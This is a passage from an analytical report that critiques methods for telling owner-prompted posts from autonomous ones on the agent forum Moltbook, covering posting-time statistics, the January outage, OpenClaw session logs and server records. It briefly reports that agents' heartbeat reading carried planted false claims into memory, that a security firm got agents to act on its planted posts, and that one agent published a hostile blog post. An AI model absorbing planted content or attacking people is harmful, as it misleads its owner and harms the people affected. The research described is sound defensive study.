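The length of the interval cancels out, so the CoV depends only on *p*, the share of opportunities at which the agent posts. It falls below 0.5 only when *p* exceeds 0.75.

| Chance of posting at each wake-up | Average gap with a four-hour timer | CoV | Li's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 hours | 0 | Autonomous |
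| 80% | 5 hours | 0.45 | Autonomous |
| 50% | 8 hours | 0.71 | Unclear |
| 10% | 40 hours | 0.95 | Unclear |

An agent that no person ever prompts qualifies as autonomous if it posts on nearly every visit, but not if it posts only on the half of its visits when it finds something to say. The measure therefore penalizes the kind of choice people have in mind when they ask whether an agent posted by itself. Following Moltbook's March instruction not to post "just because it's been a while" would have made agents look more human-influenced.

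At the other extreme, an owner can write a week's worth of posts in advance and have a timer publish one every four hours. The CoV would be close to zero, so the account would count as autonomous even though the owner chose every word. Li concedes that owners could imitate the heartbeat by scheduling their prompts, but argues that keeping up four-hour intervals over dozens of posts takes too much effort to be worthwhile. That would be true if they did it by hand, but an owner using OpenClaw's scheduled jobs needs to set the interval only once.

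The posting rate of Li's regular accounts also suggests that they were not simply following Moltbook's heartbeat file. They posted a median of 11.3 times a day, against 5.0 for the irregular accounts. An agent that visited every four hours, as the January file prescribed, and posted once per visit would post only six times a day. Some may have adopted the 30-minute interval that Moltbook introduced on February 5, and others may have been running on schedules or scripts their owners had made.

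In this simple model the CoV never goes above 1, so choosing when to post can't by itself account for the 54.8% of accounts that Li calls human-influenced. Real agents depart from the model in ways that raise the CoV, and Moltbook itself caused two of these departures.

The shutdown could make a regular posting schedule look irregular. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, except that one of its 20 gaps lasts 44 hours, Li's figure for the length of the outage. Its mean gap is then 6 hours, with a standard deviation of 8.7 hours and a CoV of 1.45, so the agent counts as human-influenced because the website was down. Li's description of the method doesn't mention removing that gap.

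The other was the change of interval. An agent that posted every four hours for five days and then, following the new file, every half-hour for five more would have 30 long gaps and 240 short ones. Its CoV would be 1.24, even though it had always posted on schedule. Few agents probably kept to their timers so exactly, but the example shows that a change to a standing instruction can look just like an owner's interference.

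### Irregular accounts that are plainly automated

Zerhoudi and colleagues applied the same statistic to the forum's busiest accounts and drew the opposite conclusion. They took the 100 most active agents still running in early March, counted posts and comments together, and found that 99 were irregular at a cut-off of 0.7. The typical gap between actions was under four minutes, and one account performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Neither a person nor a language model writes a comment that fast, so the software must have sent finished comments in batches or run many copies of the model at once.

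These accounts post irregularly because they work in bursts. In each run, an account posts a string of comments in quick succession, then nothing until the next run. The many very short gaps and few long ones produce a high CoV, so Zerhoudi and colleagues interpret irregularity as a sign of batch processing.

The two papers don't directly contradict each other, since Li left out comments and the 100 busiest accounts are hardly typical. An account could comment in bursts and still post on the hour. But the comparison shows that a high CoV can't generally be treated as a sign of human involvement.

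Zerhoudi and colleagues also tested whether the gaps fit a Poisson process, in which actions occur independently at a constant average rate. They pooled 545,833 gaps from all 100 accounts and found far too many short ones and too many long ones. Pooling makes this weaker evidence of bursts. If one account acts at random about every ten seconds and another about every hour, their combined gaps will also include too many short and long ones, even though neither account works in bursts. The finding that 26% of the gaps were shorter than a second is stronger evidence.

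Lewis lists more ordinary reasons why an unprompted agent might post off its usual schedule. Another service may trigger a run, or the forum may refuse a post and the agent try again later. The laptop running the agent may go to sleep, or the owner's credit with the model provider may run out. An agent that wakes on time may also decide against posting, as in the derivation above. Lewis concludes that regular timing can settle the question, but irregular timing is only evidence.

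If an account posts exactly on the hour, day and night, for a week, a machine is certainly doing the posting. But the owner may still have had a part in the post, as the example of the texts written on Sunday shows. Nobody can measure how strong the evidence from irregular posting times is without accounts of known origin.

### Other timing rules and their very different answers

Two other research teams needed to separate automated accounts from hand-operated ones, and each devised its own rule.

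Luo and colleagues wanted to make sure that agents' resemblance to their owners did not come from owners typing the posts. They gave each account with at least three posts up to four flags:

- fewer than 10% of its posts fell between midnight and 8 a.m. US Eastern Time;
- it was silent for more than 12 hours in a row at some point;
- its hourly number of posts varied more than that of 90% of the sample;
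- more than 90% of its posts fell on a weekend.

An account with three or more flags counted as possibly human-controlled. There were 942 of them, or 8.8% of the sample.

The first flag sensibly looks for a nightly silence, since people sleep, but it assumes that owners keep American hours. Midnight to 8 a.m. in New York is early afternoon to evening in Singapore, so an owner there who typed every post after lunch would not be flagged. Only three of the eleven owners whom Lai and colleagues interviewed lived in North America. The weekend flag can catch an agent just because of when it joined. The data cover the forum's first week and end on Monday, February 2, so an agent that joined on the Saturday had almost no chance to post on a weekday. The 12-hour-silence flag catches any agent that posts once a day, for whatever reason.

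Luo and colleagues also point out that posts as a whole were spread almost evenly around the clock, with 26.9% in the eight night hours, compared with 33% for a perfectly even spread. They take this as evidence that the forum was mostly automated. That may be true, but owners in time zones from California to Australia would also produce posts at most hours of the day, even if each posted only while awake.

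For comparison, they applied Li's rule to the same accounts and classified 2,142, or 20.1%, as human-influenced. This is far below Li's 54.8% almost entirely because the percentage is based on all 10,659 agents in the sample, and only about 4,200 of those had the three posts needed to calculate a CoV. Among the accounts with enough posts, the share was 51%, which is close to Li's result. Calculated the same way, the four flags picked out about 22% of the accounts they could be applied to.

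Lai and colleagues wanted to keep accounts that ran continuously and exclude those that someone had operated by hand for one session or abandoned. From 181,946 accounts, they kept the 38,199 that were at least 15 days old, had no more than one silence of over a week, and had made at least ten posts or comments. They then took the logarithm of each gap between an account's posts or comments and calculated the median absolute deviation, which measures how far a typical gap lies from the account's median gap. Accounts passed if this deviation was at most 1.0, and 30,076 (79%) did.

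This rule is far more lenient than Li's. With natural logarithms, a limit of 1.0 means that half of an account's gaps must lie within a factor of about 2.7 of its median gap. If the median is four hours, half the gaps must fall between roughly one and a half and eleven hours, and the rest can be any length. An account that posts at random times scores about 0.77 and passes (again the present author's calculation).

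The rule also ignores long pauses by design, so that missing data won't disqualify an account. Suppose an owner types a post every hour from seven to ten on three successive evenings. Nine of the eleven gaps are one hour and two are 21 hours. Because most gaps equal the median, the account gets a perfect score on Lai and colleagues' test of regularity. Its CoV of 1.66, however, puts it well inside Li's human-influenced group.

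| Rule | Activity counted | What the rule is meant to find | Result among accounts it could judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li: CoV above 1.0 | Posts, first two weeks | Accounts that people prompt | 54.8% of 9,838 |
| The same rule, applied by Luo and colleagues | Posts, first week | Accounts that people prompt | 51% of about 4,200 |
| Luo and colleagues: three of four flags | Posts, first week | Accounts that people operate themselves | 22% of about 4,200 |
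| Zerhoudi and colleagues: CoV of 0.7 or more | Posts and comments, 40 days | Irregular accounts, which they read as batch automation | 99 of the 100 busiest |
| Lai and colleagues: log-gap deviation above 1.0 | Posts and comments, almost five months | Accounts not run on a regular schedule | 21% of 38,199 |

The figures in this table for the share of "human" accounts on Moltbook use different definitions, so quoting one of them means choosing a definition. Li looks for owners who prompt their agents, Luo and colleagues for owners who post in the agent's place, and Lai and colleagues for accounts that nobody kept running. An agent that runs all day and is asked by its owner for a post most evenings is human-influenced in Li's sense. But it isn't what Luo and colleagues wanted to exclude, because its owner doesn't operate the account directly, and it belongs in Lai and colleagues' sample because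 it is kept running.

The samples differ as much as the definitions. Lai and colleagues required accounts to have existed longer and been more active, which removed casual accounts that people might have tried out by hand. The remaining accounts were repetitive. In their first active week, their median score for content variety was 0.17, compared with 0.31 across the whole forum. That would make sense if many of them were scripts publishing near-identical messages. But all the owners the team later interviewed had given their agents guidance or source material, so a regular schedule evidently doesn't mean that the owner is uninvolved.

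### What a time stamp says about one post

Of the four questions about a post, posting times mainly help answer what woke the agent. A steady rhythm suggests a timer, but the timer could belong to the heartbeat, a scheduled job that the owner set up, or a script that doesn't use a model. Extreme speed also gives some evidence about who chose the words, because it rules out a person typing them at that moment. Posting times don't show what determined the subject. They also can't show whether the routine forum visit or the memory clean-up led to the post in the earlier example, because the heartbeat woke the agent in both cases.

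Another limitation is that a CoV describes an account, while the dispute is usually about one post. Suppose an agent posts every four hours, 21 times in a row, and once, an hour after a post, its owner asks for a post about machine consciousness. The agent's extra post splits one four-hour gap into gaps of one hour and three, which raises the account's CoV from 0 to 0.17. Li's method still places the account in the most regular group, so the post that the owner asked for counts as the work of an autonomous agent. That post may well be the one that makes headlines.

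## The February 2026 shutdown as a natural experiment

An outage seemed to give Li a way to check the timing method without relying on what agents wrote or who owned them. Moltbook went offline on January 31, after security researchers found its database open to anyone. During the outage, Moltbook canceled every agent's access key, according to VKTR's *Moltbook, "the homepage for the agent internet"*. Li treats this as a natural experiment, an event that no researcher arranged but that affects some groups differently from others. The revised paper relies mainly on this episode to show that irregular accounts are the ones people prompt.

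### What the reset should have done

Because the old keys had been canceled, no agent could post until it had a new one, whether a timer or an owner's message had started its run. The order in which agents returned therefore depended on who had to supply the new key.

Suppose only owners could restore their agents' access. People who chat with their agents every day would soon notice the failure and fix it. An agent whose owner had set it up and forgotten about it would keep starting up and failing to log in. If irregular posting is a sign that an owner is prompting the agent, irregular accounts should then be unusually common among the first to return.

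Alternatively, scheduled agents may have been able to resume without help, perhaps by requesting new keys themselves. They would have returned within about one interval, which was four hours that week, while owners who prompt their agents would have returned gradually as they heard the news. Regular accounts should then be unusually common among the first accounts back. If regularity is unrelated to prompting, the first accounts back should be about as regular as other accounts with a similar history.

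The first two predictions are opposites, so a researcher has to establish how the reset worked before looking at the results. Otherwise, the researcher could mistake an excess of either kind of account for confirmation.

Even a clear result would mainly show which owners were watching their agents. An owner might restore the key within an hour and then let the agent run on its timer for a month. Owners with something to sell also had a reason to hurry. Li found that the share of promotional posts rose from 20.1% before the shutdown to 28.0% on February 3–5, and suggests that promoters reconnected fastest.

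### Who came back first

Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts posting in the first six hours after the restart were irregular, with a CoV above 1.0, compared with 36.9% overall. The paper doesn't give the number of accounts, but the test statistic implies about 500 at most. In Li's short-window calculations, 9.2% of active accounts looked autonomous from January 30 to February 2, compared with 47.9% from February 3 to 6.

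Li's explanations of these two results contradict each other. Li says irregular accounts came back first because regular agents had to wait for their owners to notice the outage and log them in again. But Li also says the autonomous share jumped because heartbeat agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed posting before their owners re-engaged. The figures themselves could both be right, since six hours are a small part of four days. Both explanations are still in the latest version, the revision of February 12.

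The 36.9% is also out of date. It nearly matches the 36.8% in Li's first version, but the figure in the revision is 54.8%. The revision still repeats the old comparison with the same test statistic, so Li apparently did not rerun the test. Replacing 36.9% with 54.8% would not fix the comparison, because the 87.7% presumably comes from the old classification too. The paper also gives 87.7% as the share of first contacts between agents after the restart that came through new posts. This may be a coincidence, but it is worth checking.

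A more serious problem is that the 44-hour gap alone can push a regular four-hour agent's CoV above 1, as in the earlier example with 20 gaps. If the agent has *k* ordinary gaps besides the long one,

CoV = 10√*k* / (*k* + 11)

This is above 1 for every *k* from 2 to 76. An agent that posted every four hours from January 28 to February 10 would have about 73 ordinary gaps. An agent that kept exactly to that schedule therefore counts as human-influenced if it posted on both sides of the outage and often enough for Li to classify it. Every account that came back after the outage has the outage gap, but many accounts in the overall figure don't, because they stopped before the outage or joined after it. So Li could have found a much larger share of irregular accounts among the early returners than overall, even if no owner had prompted any posts.

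The same gap may explain much of the jump from 9.2% to 47.9%. If the site reopened on February 2, only the first window contains the outage, so an agent that behaved the same way throughout could count as human-influenced in the first window and autonomous in the second.

### When was Moltbook offline?

According to Li's methods section, the site went down at 17:35 UTC on January 31 and returned at 13:25 on February 3. That is almost 68 hours, but the paper repeatedly gives the length as 44. A single wrong date would account for the difference. Either the site came back on February 2, or it went down on February 1, as the introduction states at one point. Li's data favor a return on February 2, because the four accounts that later flooded the comments left 101 comments that day. If the site had returned on February 3, it would have been offline for all of February 2.

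But an outage from January 31 to February 2 would cover all of February 1, and other researchers have posts from that day. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection with posts from every day between January 27 and April 14. *MoltNet* (2026) lists four other collections with data from February 1, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found a spike in activity around February 1 and 2.

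Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, found that the Observatory archive contains no comments for about 42 hours from the morning of January 31, but 38,166 posts from the same period. Eziz concludes that the platform did not halt completely. However, most of those posts could date from the hours before the shutdown. Li counted nearly 43,000 posts on January 31, and the totals in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggest that no more than about 6,000 of them had appeared by 11:30 that morning. The missing comments may also reflect the archive's methods, since Gautam and colleagues began collecting comments only on February 2. Still, at least some posts carry the date February 1, so either the shutdown was partial or its recorded times are wrong.

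The dates matter because Li's analysis starts the post-restart period at 13:25 on February 3. If the site reopened a day earlier, the accounts in the six-hour group had a day to return before that period began, and the posts from that day belong to neither period. If the site never closed completely, some of the "returning" accounts may not have been away.

### The themes that faded

Li also searched for six themes that had made headlines and compared their share of posts before the shutdown and after the restart. The first version covered posts up to February 5, and the revision extended the period after the restart to February 10.

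| Theme | Share before | Share after (revision) | Fall by February 5 | Fall by February 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-human posts | 0.43% | 0.06% | 3.05-fold | 7.22-fold |
| "My human" | 17.2% | 4.4% | 2.47-fold | 3.93-fold |
| Crustafarianism, the crustacean religion | 0.51% | 0.18% | – | 2.88-fold |
| Consciousness | 10.2% | 4.0% | – | 2.53-fold |
| Cryptocurrency | – | – | – | 2.48-fold |
| Secret languages | 0.75% | 0.48% | None (slight rise) | 1.55-fold |

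Li argues that when owners had to restore access, themes that depended on their efforts collapsed, while those that agents could spread by themselves survived. On this view, people were responsible for most of the anti-human posts, and agents played a larger role in the secret languages.

If the reset had locked owners out, the declines should have been steepest just after the restart and then shrunk as owners obtained new keys. The two versions of the paper together show that the declines grew instead. Anti-human posts made up 0.14% of the total on February 3–5 and 0.06% once Li added five more days, so their share in the added days must have been even lower. Talk of secret languages did not decline until after February 5. This looks more like fading interest than owners losing and regaining access.

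Li doesn't attribute the second-largest fall, that of the phrase "my human", to owners either. Li traces the phrase to Moltbook's skill file and explains its decline by a temporary disruption of the file's suggestions. The paper gives no evidence of such a disruption, and agents that had installed the file already had a copy. But if "my human" could fall almost fourfold without owners withdrawing, the consciousness theme, which fell less, could have done so too.

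Li's criteria for calling a theme human-seeded also changed between versions. At first, a theme qualified only if the account that first posted about it was irregular. In the revision, a theme also qualifies if its share fell by more than half, which moved anti-human posts from "mixed" to "likely human-seeded". Li added this rule after publishing the threefold fall in those posts.

### Other reasons for the falls

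Fading novelty is probably the simplest explanation. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* reports only about 400 posts on January 29 and 7,400 on January 30, so almost all of Li's "before" period comes from two days when the forum was new and famous. Owners may have tired of asking for manifestos, and agents may have found fewer manifestos in the feed to answer. Fortune (2026) describes how one post about robot consciousness enters the context of every agent that reads it and triggers more posts like it. An interruption of a day or two could break such a chain even if every post in it came from a heartbeat.

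The population of agents also changed. Li counted 37,130 agents that first posted after February 5, about two-thirds of all the posting agents in the collection. The reset could not have locked these agents out, because they had not yet joined, but their posts still affect how common each theme was after the reset.

Moltbook also changed its instructions during the "after" period. From February 5, a shorter visiting interval gave agents on timers up to eight times as many chances to post, which could reduce the share of posts that owners requested even if owners made as many requests as before. Three days later, Moltbook limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. This limit probably had less effect on the themes, because Zerhoudi and colleagues found that new agents' total first-day activity fell by 88% but their posts fell only from 3.78 to 3.57 per agent.

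News coverage gave agents and owners other things to write about. By February 3, Fortune was reporting on fake OpenClaw skills that infected computers with malware. Li found that technical posts rose by 33.4% after the restart while casual social posts fell by 59.8%. This shift might have happened because the forum had just had a security scare or because casual owners had not bothered to reconnect, so it doesn't favor either explanation.

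Growth in total posts seems a less likely cause, at least in Li's collection, which has fewer posts per day for February 6–10 (about 27,000 on average) than for January 31. But Li may have missed many posts. Gautam and colleagues report 371,085 posts for February 9 alone, more than the 226,938 in Li's entire collection, so the shares after the restart depend heavily on which posts a researcher captured.

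They also depend on the search terms. Li's terms for anti-human posts include "humans are" and "obsolete", so a post about how kind humans are, or one about obsolete software, would be counted as anti-human. The cryptocurrency search used a few token names and words such as "memecoin", so it would miss most of the automated token-minting messages. Those messages filled so much of the submolt "general" in February that cryptocurrency content is very unlikely to have declined by more than half.

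### What a sound version would need

Li acknowledges that the method "lacks ground truth labels", meaning posts known to be either prompted or autonomous, and recommends controlled experiments in which researchers know which agents people are prompting. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), a study of two months of Moltbook data, also states that its researchers cannot tell autonomous agents from those that people direct or operate.

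If a few dozen owners had kept every message they sent to their agents, researchers could have checked how many prompted agents the CoV classed as human-influenced, how many unprompted ones it classed that way by mistake, and which group reconnected first. Moltbook's records of when each account received its new key would have shown how long owners took to respond, instead of researchers having to infer it from posts.

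The analysis of return order could be improved even without labels. Li could have classified accounts using only their posts from before the shutdown, then compared the early returners with other accounts that were active in that period. But the forum was so new that many accounts would have had few posts to classify. An agent that joined at noon on January 30 and posted every four hours would have had only eight posts when the site went down. Leaving the outage gap out of the calculation would have kept more accounts in the sample. The analysis of themes could have followed the same accounts across the outage to remove the effect of newcomers.

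The predictions also needed to be written down before anyone looked at the data. They should have covered whether scheduled agents could reconnect without their owners, which themes would fall, which would stay level, and how quickly the falls would reverse.

None of this would separate the effect of the reset from the effects of fading novelty or the news, which reached everyone at the same time. To separate them, Moltbook would have to cancel the keys of a random half of accounts and compare the two halves over the same days. It could hardly have left half the keys working after a security breach, but it could run this test during a routine key renewal.

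## What logs and platform records can show

Li had no posts of known origin to test the timing method on. Many owners could have supplied some, because OpenClaw keeps a session log on the owner's machine that records what started a run, what the model read and which tools it used. The messaging app, the model's provider and Moltbook may also have records of the same post, each covering a different part of its history.

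| Record | Who holds it | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session log | The owner | The trigger, messages, tool calls and their results | Posts sent without the agent |
| Chat history | The owner and the messaging app | What the owner wrote to the agent, and when | Timer runs and anything the agent did silently |
| Request records | The model's provider | The text the model received and produced | Whether a person or a timer supplied that text |
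| Server records | Moltbook | The account, text, time and perhaps network address | Everything before the web request |
| Public data | Anyone | The text, time, votes and replies | Network addresses and private messages as well |

The provider of a hosted model receives everything the model reads, so its records could be almost as informative as the owner's. The provider's terms and the customer's settings determine whether it keeps those records and for how long. If the owner runs the model at home, no provider has such records.

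### What OpenClaw writes down

A July 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Session management deep dive* describes an index of sessions and a transcript for each one. The transcript contains the messages, the model's tool calls and their results. Each transcript entry points to the one before it, so a reader can trace a post back to the input that preceded it.

Every session also has a key that indicates how its runs start. OpenClaw's *Session keys, ids, and transcript events* lists different patterns for the main chat, scheduled jobs and webhooks. The key doesn't distinguish runs started by the owner from heartbeat runs, which by default use the main chat's session. But the index records the time of the last real message from a user or channel, which timer runs don't change.

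An entry labeled "user" doesn't always come from a person. OpenClaw stores the heartbeat's prompt as a user message, though OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes markers that identify these entries in later versions. A prompt sent from one session to another also gets the "user" label, with a tag showing its source, according to OpenClaw's *Transcript hygiene*. Anyone who counted every "user" entry as a prompt from the owner would greatly overestimate how often owners prompt their agents.

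Files are harder to trace. If the model opens a file with a tool, the transcript includes the call and the file's contents. But OpenClaw loads the personality and memory files directly into the system prompt, the standing text that precedes the conversation, and the transcript may not include that text. A separate recorder can supply it. OpenClaw's *Trajectory bundles*, from December 2026, calls this a "flight recorder" and lists the full prompt among what it captures. The recorder is on by default, but it keeps at most 10 MiB per session and deletes runs after 14 days, and owners can switch it off.

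### One post in an invented log

Here is an invented, summarized log for the post about the deleted note. The agent follows Moltbook's January instructions and visits the forum every four hours.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 12:10 | Telegram message from the owner: keep notes about people short and kind |
| 19:30 | Heartbeat prompt, stored as a user message |
| 19:30 | Tool call: read the checklist. The weekly memory clean-up is due; the next Moltbook visit is not due until 21:30 |
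| 19:31 | Tool call: read the memory file. It contains the unkind note and the line "my human enjoys my posts about memory" |
| 19:32 | Tool call: delete the note |
| 19:33 | Tool call: send the two-sentence post to Moltbook, which accepts it |
| 19:33 | Final reply: the fixed acknowledgement that nothing needs attention |

The heartbeat woke the agent. The owner's last message was more than seven hours old, and the entry at 19:30 has the heartbeat's standard wording.

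The model composed the two sentences, since they first appear in its tool call. If the owner had dictated them, they would appear in an earlier message or file.

The subject came from the agent's current task, because the agent wrote about something it had done a minute earlier. The owner still had some influence on the subject. The noon message didn't mention posting, but it may be why the agent deleted the note, and without the deletion the agent would have had nothing to write about.

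It is less clear why the model posted at all. No visit was due and nobody had asked for a post that day, but the line in the memory file could have encouraged one. That line may have come from the owner writing "post more about memory, I love those" three weeks earlier. If so, the owner's nudge had become a standing instruction, and the post was not wholly self-initiated. Or the line may have been the model's own conclusion from a thumbs-up.

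The log would distinguish the other histories more easily. The request in chat would appear as a message from the owner just before the post. The routine visit would appear as the agent fetching Moltbook's instruction file. The post typed on the bus would leave no entry, but a missing entry could also mean that somebody had deleted part of the log or that a stranger had used the account's key.

### Where the log stops

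An investigator would need the log from three weeks earlier to find out where the memory line came from, and that log may no longer exist. By July, OpenClaw removed session records by default after 30 days without activity. For scheduled jobs that run in their own session, the limit was 24 hours. An owner whose job posted to Moltbook every morning could therefore lose each transcript by the next day and keep only a list of when the job had run. The owner's request might survive in Telegram if the owner had made it there and not deleted the chat.

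The log sometimes contains more than the model received. When a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw replaces the older part of the model's input with a summary, a step called compaction, but the original messages can stay in the transcript. An owner's request from a week earlier may therefore be in the log even though it was not in the model's input when it wrote the post.

An agent's memory may also fail to record where an idea came from. In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a private copy of Moltbook and had agents running the January 24 version of OpenClaw read false claims there during heartbeats. Routine memory-saving carried the claims into long-term memory at rates of up to 91%, and the claims influenced behavior in a later session at rates of up to 76%. The claims concerned software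 security, finance and academic references, not what to post, but the same process could save another agent's remark without its source. For example, a saved line such as "My human enjoys my posts about memory" might have started as a different agent's comment about a different human.

Zhang and colleagues also mention a change proposed on February 16 that would remove uneventful heartbeats from the transcript. Without those entries, nobody could count how often an agent woke up and did nothing, a count that would be useful for checking the timing method.

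Owners can alter the log too. OpenClaw describes the transcript as append-only, but this refers to how the software writes to the file and doesn't stop anyone else from editing it. OpenClaw warns that any user or program with access to the files can read them, and any with write permission can change them. The agent may be one of these, since it often has tools for editing files.

Selective disclosure takes even less effort. An owner could publish the invented log from 19:30 onward and leave out the message from noon. Even an honest owner has good reason to cut parts of a log, because OpenClaw doesn't mask passwords in stored transcripts and the main chat is full of private conversation.

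A complete and accurate log shows what came before a post, but not which part of it led the agent to post. In the example, the model had the memory line, the noon message and Moltbook's general invitation to take part. If the owner asked the agent why it posted, the model would generate an explanation that might be wrong. A controlled replay would be a better test. The owner would run the agent from the same starting state with and without the memory line, many times each because models vary from run to run. If the agent posted in 14 of 20 runs with the line and 3 of 20 without it, the line was probably a large part of the reason for the post.

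### What Moltbook's servers could record

Moltbook's servers receive nothing until the agent contacts the site, when they can record the account, text, time and network address. But an owner can send the same request from the same computer, so these records can't distinguish a post the agent decided to make from one the owner sent directly.

Network addresses could still reveal one machine posting through hundreds of accounts, or a key suddenly in use in another country. Records on other sites can also help, as they did when people searched for the owner of the agent MJ Rathbun because of its hostile blog post.

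Outsiders saw some of Moltbook's records in late January, when the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's database. *Hacking Moltbook* reports about 1.5 million registered agents and roughly 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. Wiz concludes that the forum was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

The ratio is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because it is an average and Moltbook put no limit on registrations. If a single script had created 1.4 million of the accounts, the remaining 100,000 would come to about six per owner. Most registered accounts also never posted, and the posting accounts in Li's incomplete collection come to about three per owner.

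Somebody with 88 agents can hardly chat with each one before it posts, and more likely uses standing instructions or a script. The greater problem for attribution is that seemingly independent agents may have the same owner. Ten agents that agree about machine consciousness, for example, could all be following one person's personality file.

### Posts from the days of the open database

The database contained the key of every registered agent, so anyone who found the database could post as any of them. Until 00:44 UTC on February 1, outsiders could also rewrite existing posts. Wiz changed the title and text of one post as a test.

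For a January post, then, even the link between the account and its agent is uncertain. A stranger could have written the post with the agent's key or changed its text later. Moltbook blocked access to the keys at 23:29 UTC on January 31, but keys copied earlier would have worked until Moltbook canceled them. A January post downloaded in February may differ from what the agent published, and researchers could detect a change only by comparing it with an earlier copy, if somebody had saved one.

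Wiz describes no tampering other than its own test. Another security researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same flaw independently, so others may have found it too. Most ordinary posts were probably not tampered with, since few people would have had a reason to alter them. Famous accounts were more tempting targets, and their keys were among those exposed.

Wiz's timeline adds to the doubts about when Moltbook was offline. At 00:31 on February 1, almost seven hours after the outage began according to Li's methods section, Wiz discovered that it could edit posts. Either the site was still up, or its database kept accepting changes while the pages were down.

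The database also contained 4,060 private conversations between agents. An agent can take a subject from a private message as easily as from the public feed, so a post with no apparent source may have one that forum readers can't see.

In *Lessons from Moltbook*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tran (2026) writes that a Moltbook account could be a genuine agent, a hijacked agent, an agent scripted by a person, or a person. Moltbook's public data isn't enough to rule out any of these for a January post.

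### Proof of an owner and proof of a model

Owners claim their agents on Moltbook by posting on X, which links each agent to an X account and gives investigators somebody to ask. The link doesn't show who prompted any later post, and a person with several X accounts can claim several agents while appearing to be several owners. January claims are less reliable than later ones because the open database included the codes and tokens Moltbook used to verify them. By June 6, Moltbook listed 206,839 "human-verified" agents out of 2,895,874, or about 7%.

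In February, Moltbook also introduced a "reverse CAPTCHA", a test meant to keep people out. Before a post goes up, the account has to solve a math problem about lobsters, written in garbled text, within a short time. Language models can read such text much faster than people.

*When Agents Talk* reports that people could pass the test themselves or with a model's help, and that ordinary programs could still post. It also found two spam campaigns that peaked at about 5,000 posts in a single minute. Those posts date from January 28 to February 13, so some or all of them may predate the test.

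Even a perfect version of the test would show only that a language model was available when the post went up. An agent that publishes its owner's dictated post word for word can pass without any trickery.

### More than a thousand machines

Server records have been more useful for showing that agents read the forum. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes an experiment in which a security company put its own posts on Moltbook and counted the machines that acted on them. In less than a week, the company recorded more than 1,600 visits from more than 1,000 network addresses in over 70 countries. This evidence doesn't depend on what the agents wrote about themselves.

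Zenity Labs believes that the agents found the posts during a heartbeat or while browsing. Heartbeats are a likely explanation for many of the visits, because the posts stayed near the top of the list of new posts for only five to ten minutes and few owners would have had reason to send an agent to one of them. But Zenity Labs' server couldn't record what had prompted each visit, and an owner who wrote "go and look around Moltbook" would have produced the same kind of visit.

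The number of addresses can differ from the number of agents, because several agents can share an address and a laptop's address can change when it moves. Zenity Labs calls its count a lower bound, but also treats it as evidence that the active population was far smaller than people believed. The count is weak evidence for this, because other posts may have pushed Zenity's down the list before many active agents saw them.

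Fewer than half of the addresses, 468, were in the United States. This is another reason to doubt Luo and colleagues' assumption of American hours, although some of the addresses may belong to rented servers far from the owner.

The count is evidence that agents read on a schedule, but not that they posted on one. However, Zenity Labs also saw other agents publish their own versions of its posts. The subject of those versions evidently came from the feed, even if an owner had asked for a post. Readers of the later versions had no way to discover that the subject originated with a company that had a plan.

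### Recording and signing the trigger

Since buying Moltbook in March 2026, Meta does not appear to have added a label that shows what triggered a post, or a way for owners to attach part of a log. By late 2026, however, OpenClaw had a feature called execution identity, which records who or what started a run and by what route. OpenClaw's *Audit history* explains that the feature is off unless the owner turns it on, and that records can go missing, so "Absence of a row proves nothing". According to OpenClaw's *Audit records*, the information expires after 30 days, and a shared password is not enough to identify a person.

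With this feature on, an owner could show that a Telegram message from a particular person started a run. But the record doesn't include the message itself, so an investigator would still need the transcript to find out whether the person asked for a post or something else.

Other developers have tried to make logs harder to falsify. Constellation Network's *gate-oc-audit*, a plugin for OpenClaw, stores prompts and tool calls in a hash chain. Each record includes a short fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an old record breaks the chain from that point on. Another method signs each permitted action with a private key, so outsiders can check the record with the matching public key.

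Both methods would make it harder to rewrite a log after a post became famous. But an owner who controls the machine could build a new chain, unless somebody else already had a copy of an earlier fingerprint. A signature shows which key signed a record, but it doesn't show that the record is complete. And if the owner posts from a phone with the agent's key, the agent's log has no record of the post to sign.

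Moltbook could have agents' software send a signed record of the trigger with each post, and display the trigger as "heartbeat", "scheduled job" or "owner's message". Readers could then tell what woke the agent, provided that the owner hadn't tampered with the software, but they would learn little else. The routine visit and the memory clean-up would both be labelled "heartbeat", and a text the owner wrote on Sunday for publication on Tuesday would be labelled "scheduled job".

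Publishing a fingerprint of the log with each post would be more informative. If people later disputed the post's origin, the owner could release the log, and anyone could check that it hadn't changed since the post went up. The owner could keep the log private until then, but readers would have no way to check it if the owner refused to release it.

Records are easier to use when the agent works for an organization. Anthropic's *Review what Claude Tag has done* describes a workplace agent, still in beta. Administrators can look up the agent's scheduled routines and saved memory and trace an action to its source, without needing the cooperation of the employee who made the request. On Moltbook, the best records usually belong to the owner, whose role in the post is in question.

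## What owners and their agents say

When a log is missing or private, the simplest way to find out who prompted a post is to ask the owner. Owners usually know whether they asked for it, and they can explain what they meant by a line in the personality file. They know less about what their agents did overnight, since an agent can post without notifying anyone and can save lines to its memory that the owner never reads. Some owners also have a reason to be less than truthful. A post that nobody requested makes a better story, and an owner whose agent has caused offense, as MJ Rathbun did, may want to play down their part.

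Journalists have questioned a few owners about particular posts, but only Lai and colleagues appear to have asked a group of Moltbook owners how they run their agents. They wanted to know why most agents' writing grows more repetitive over the weeks while some keep producing varied and unusual posts. They weren't trying to establish who prompted each post, so much of what they learned is only indirect evidence on that question.

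### Finding owners through X

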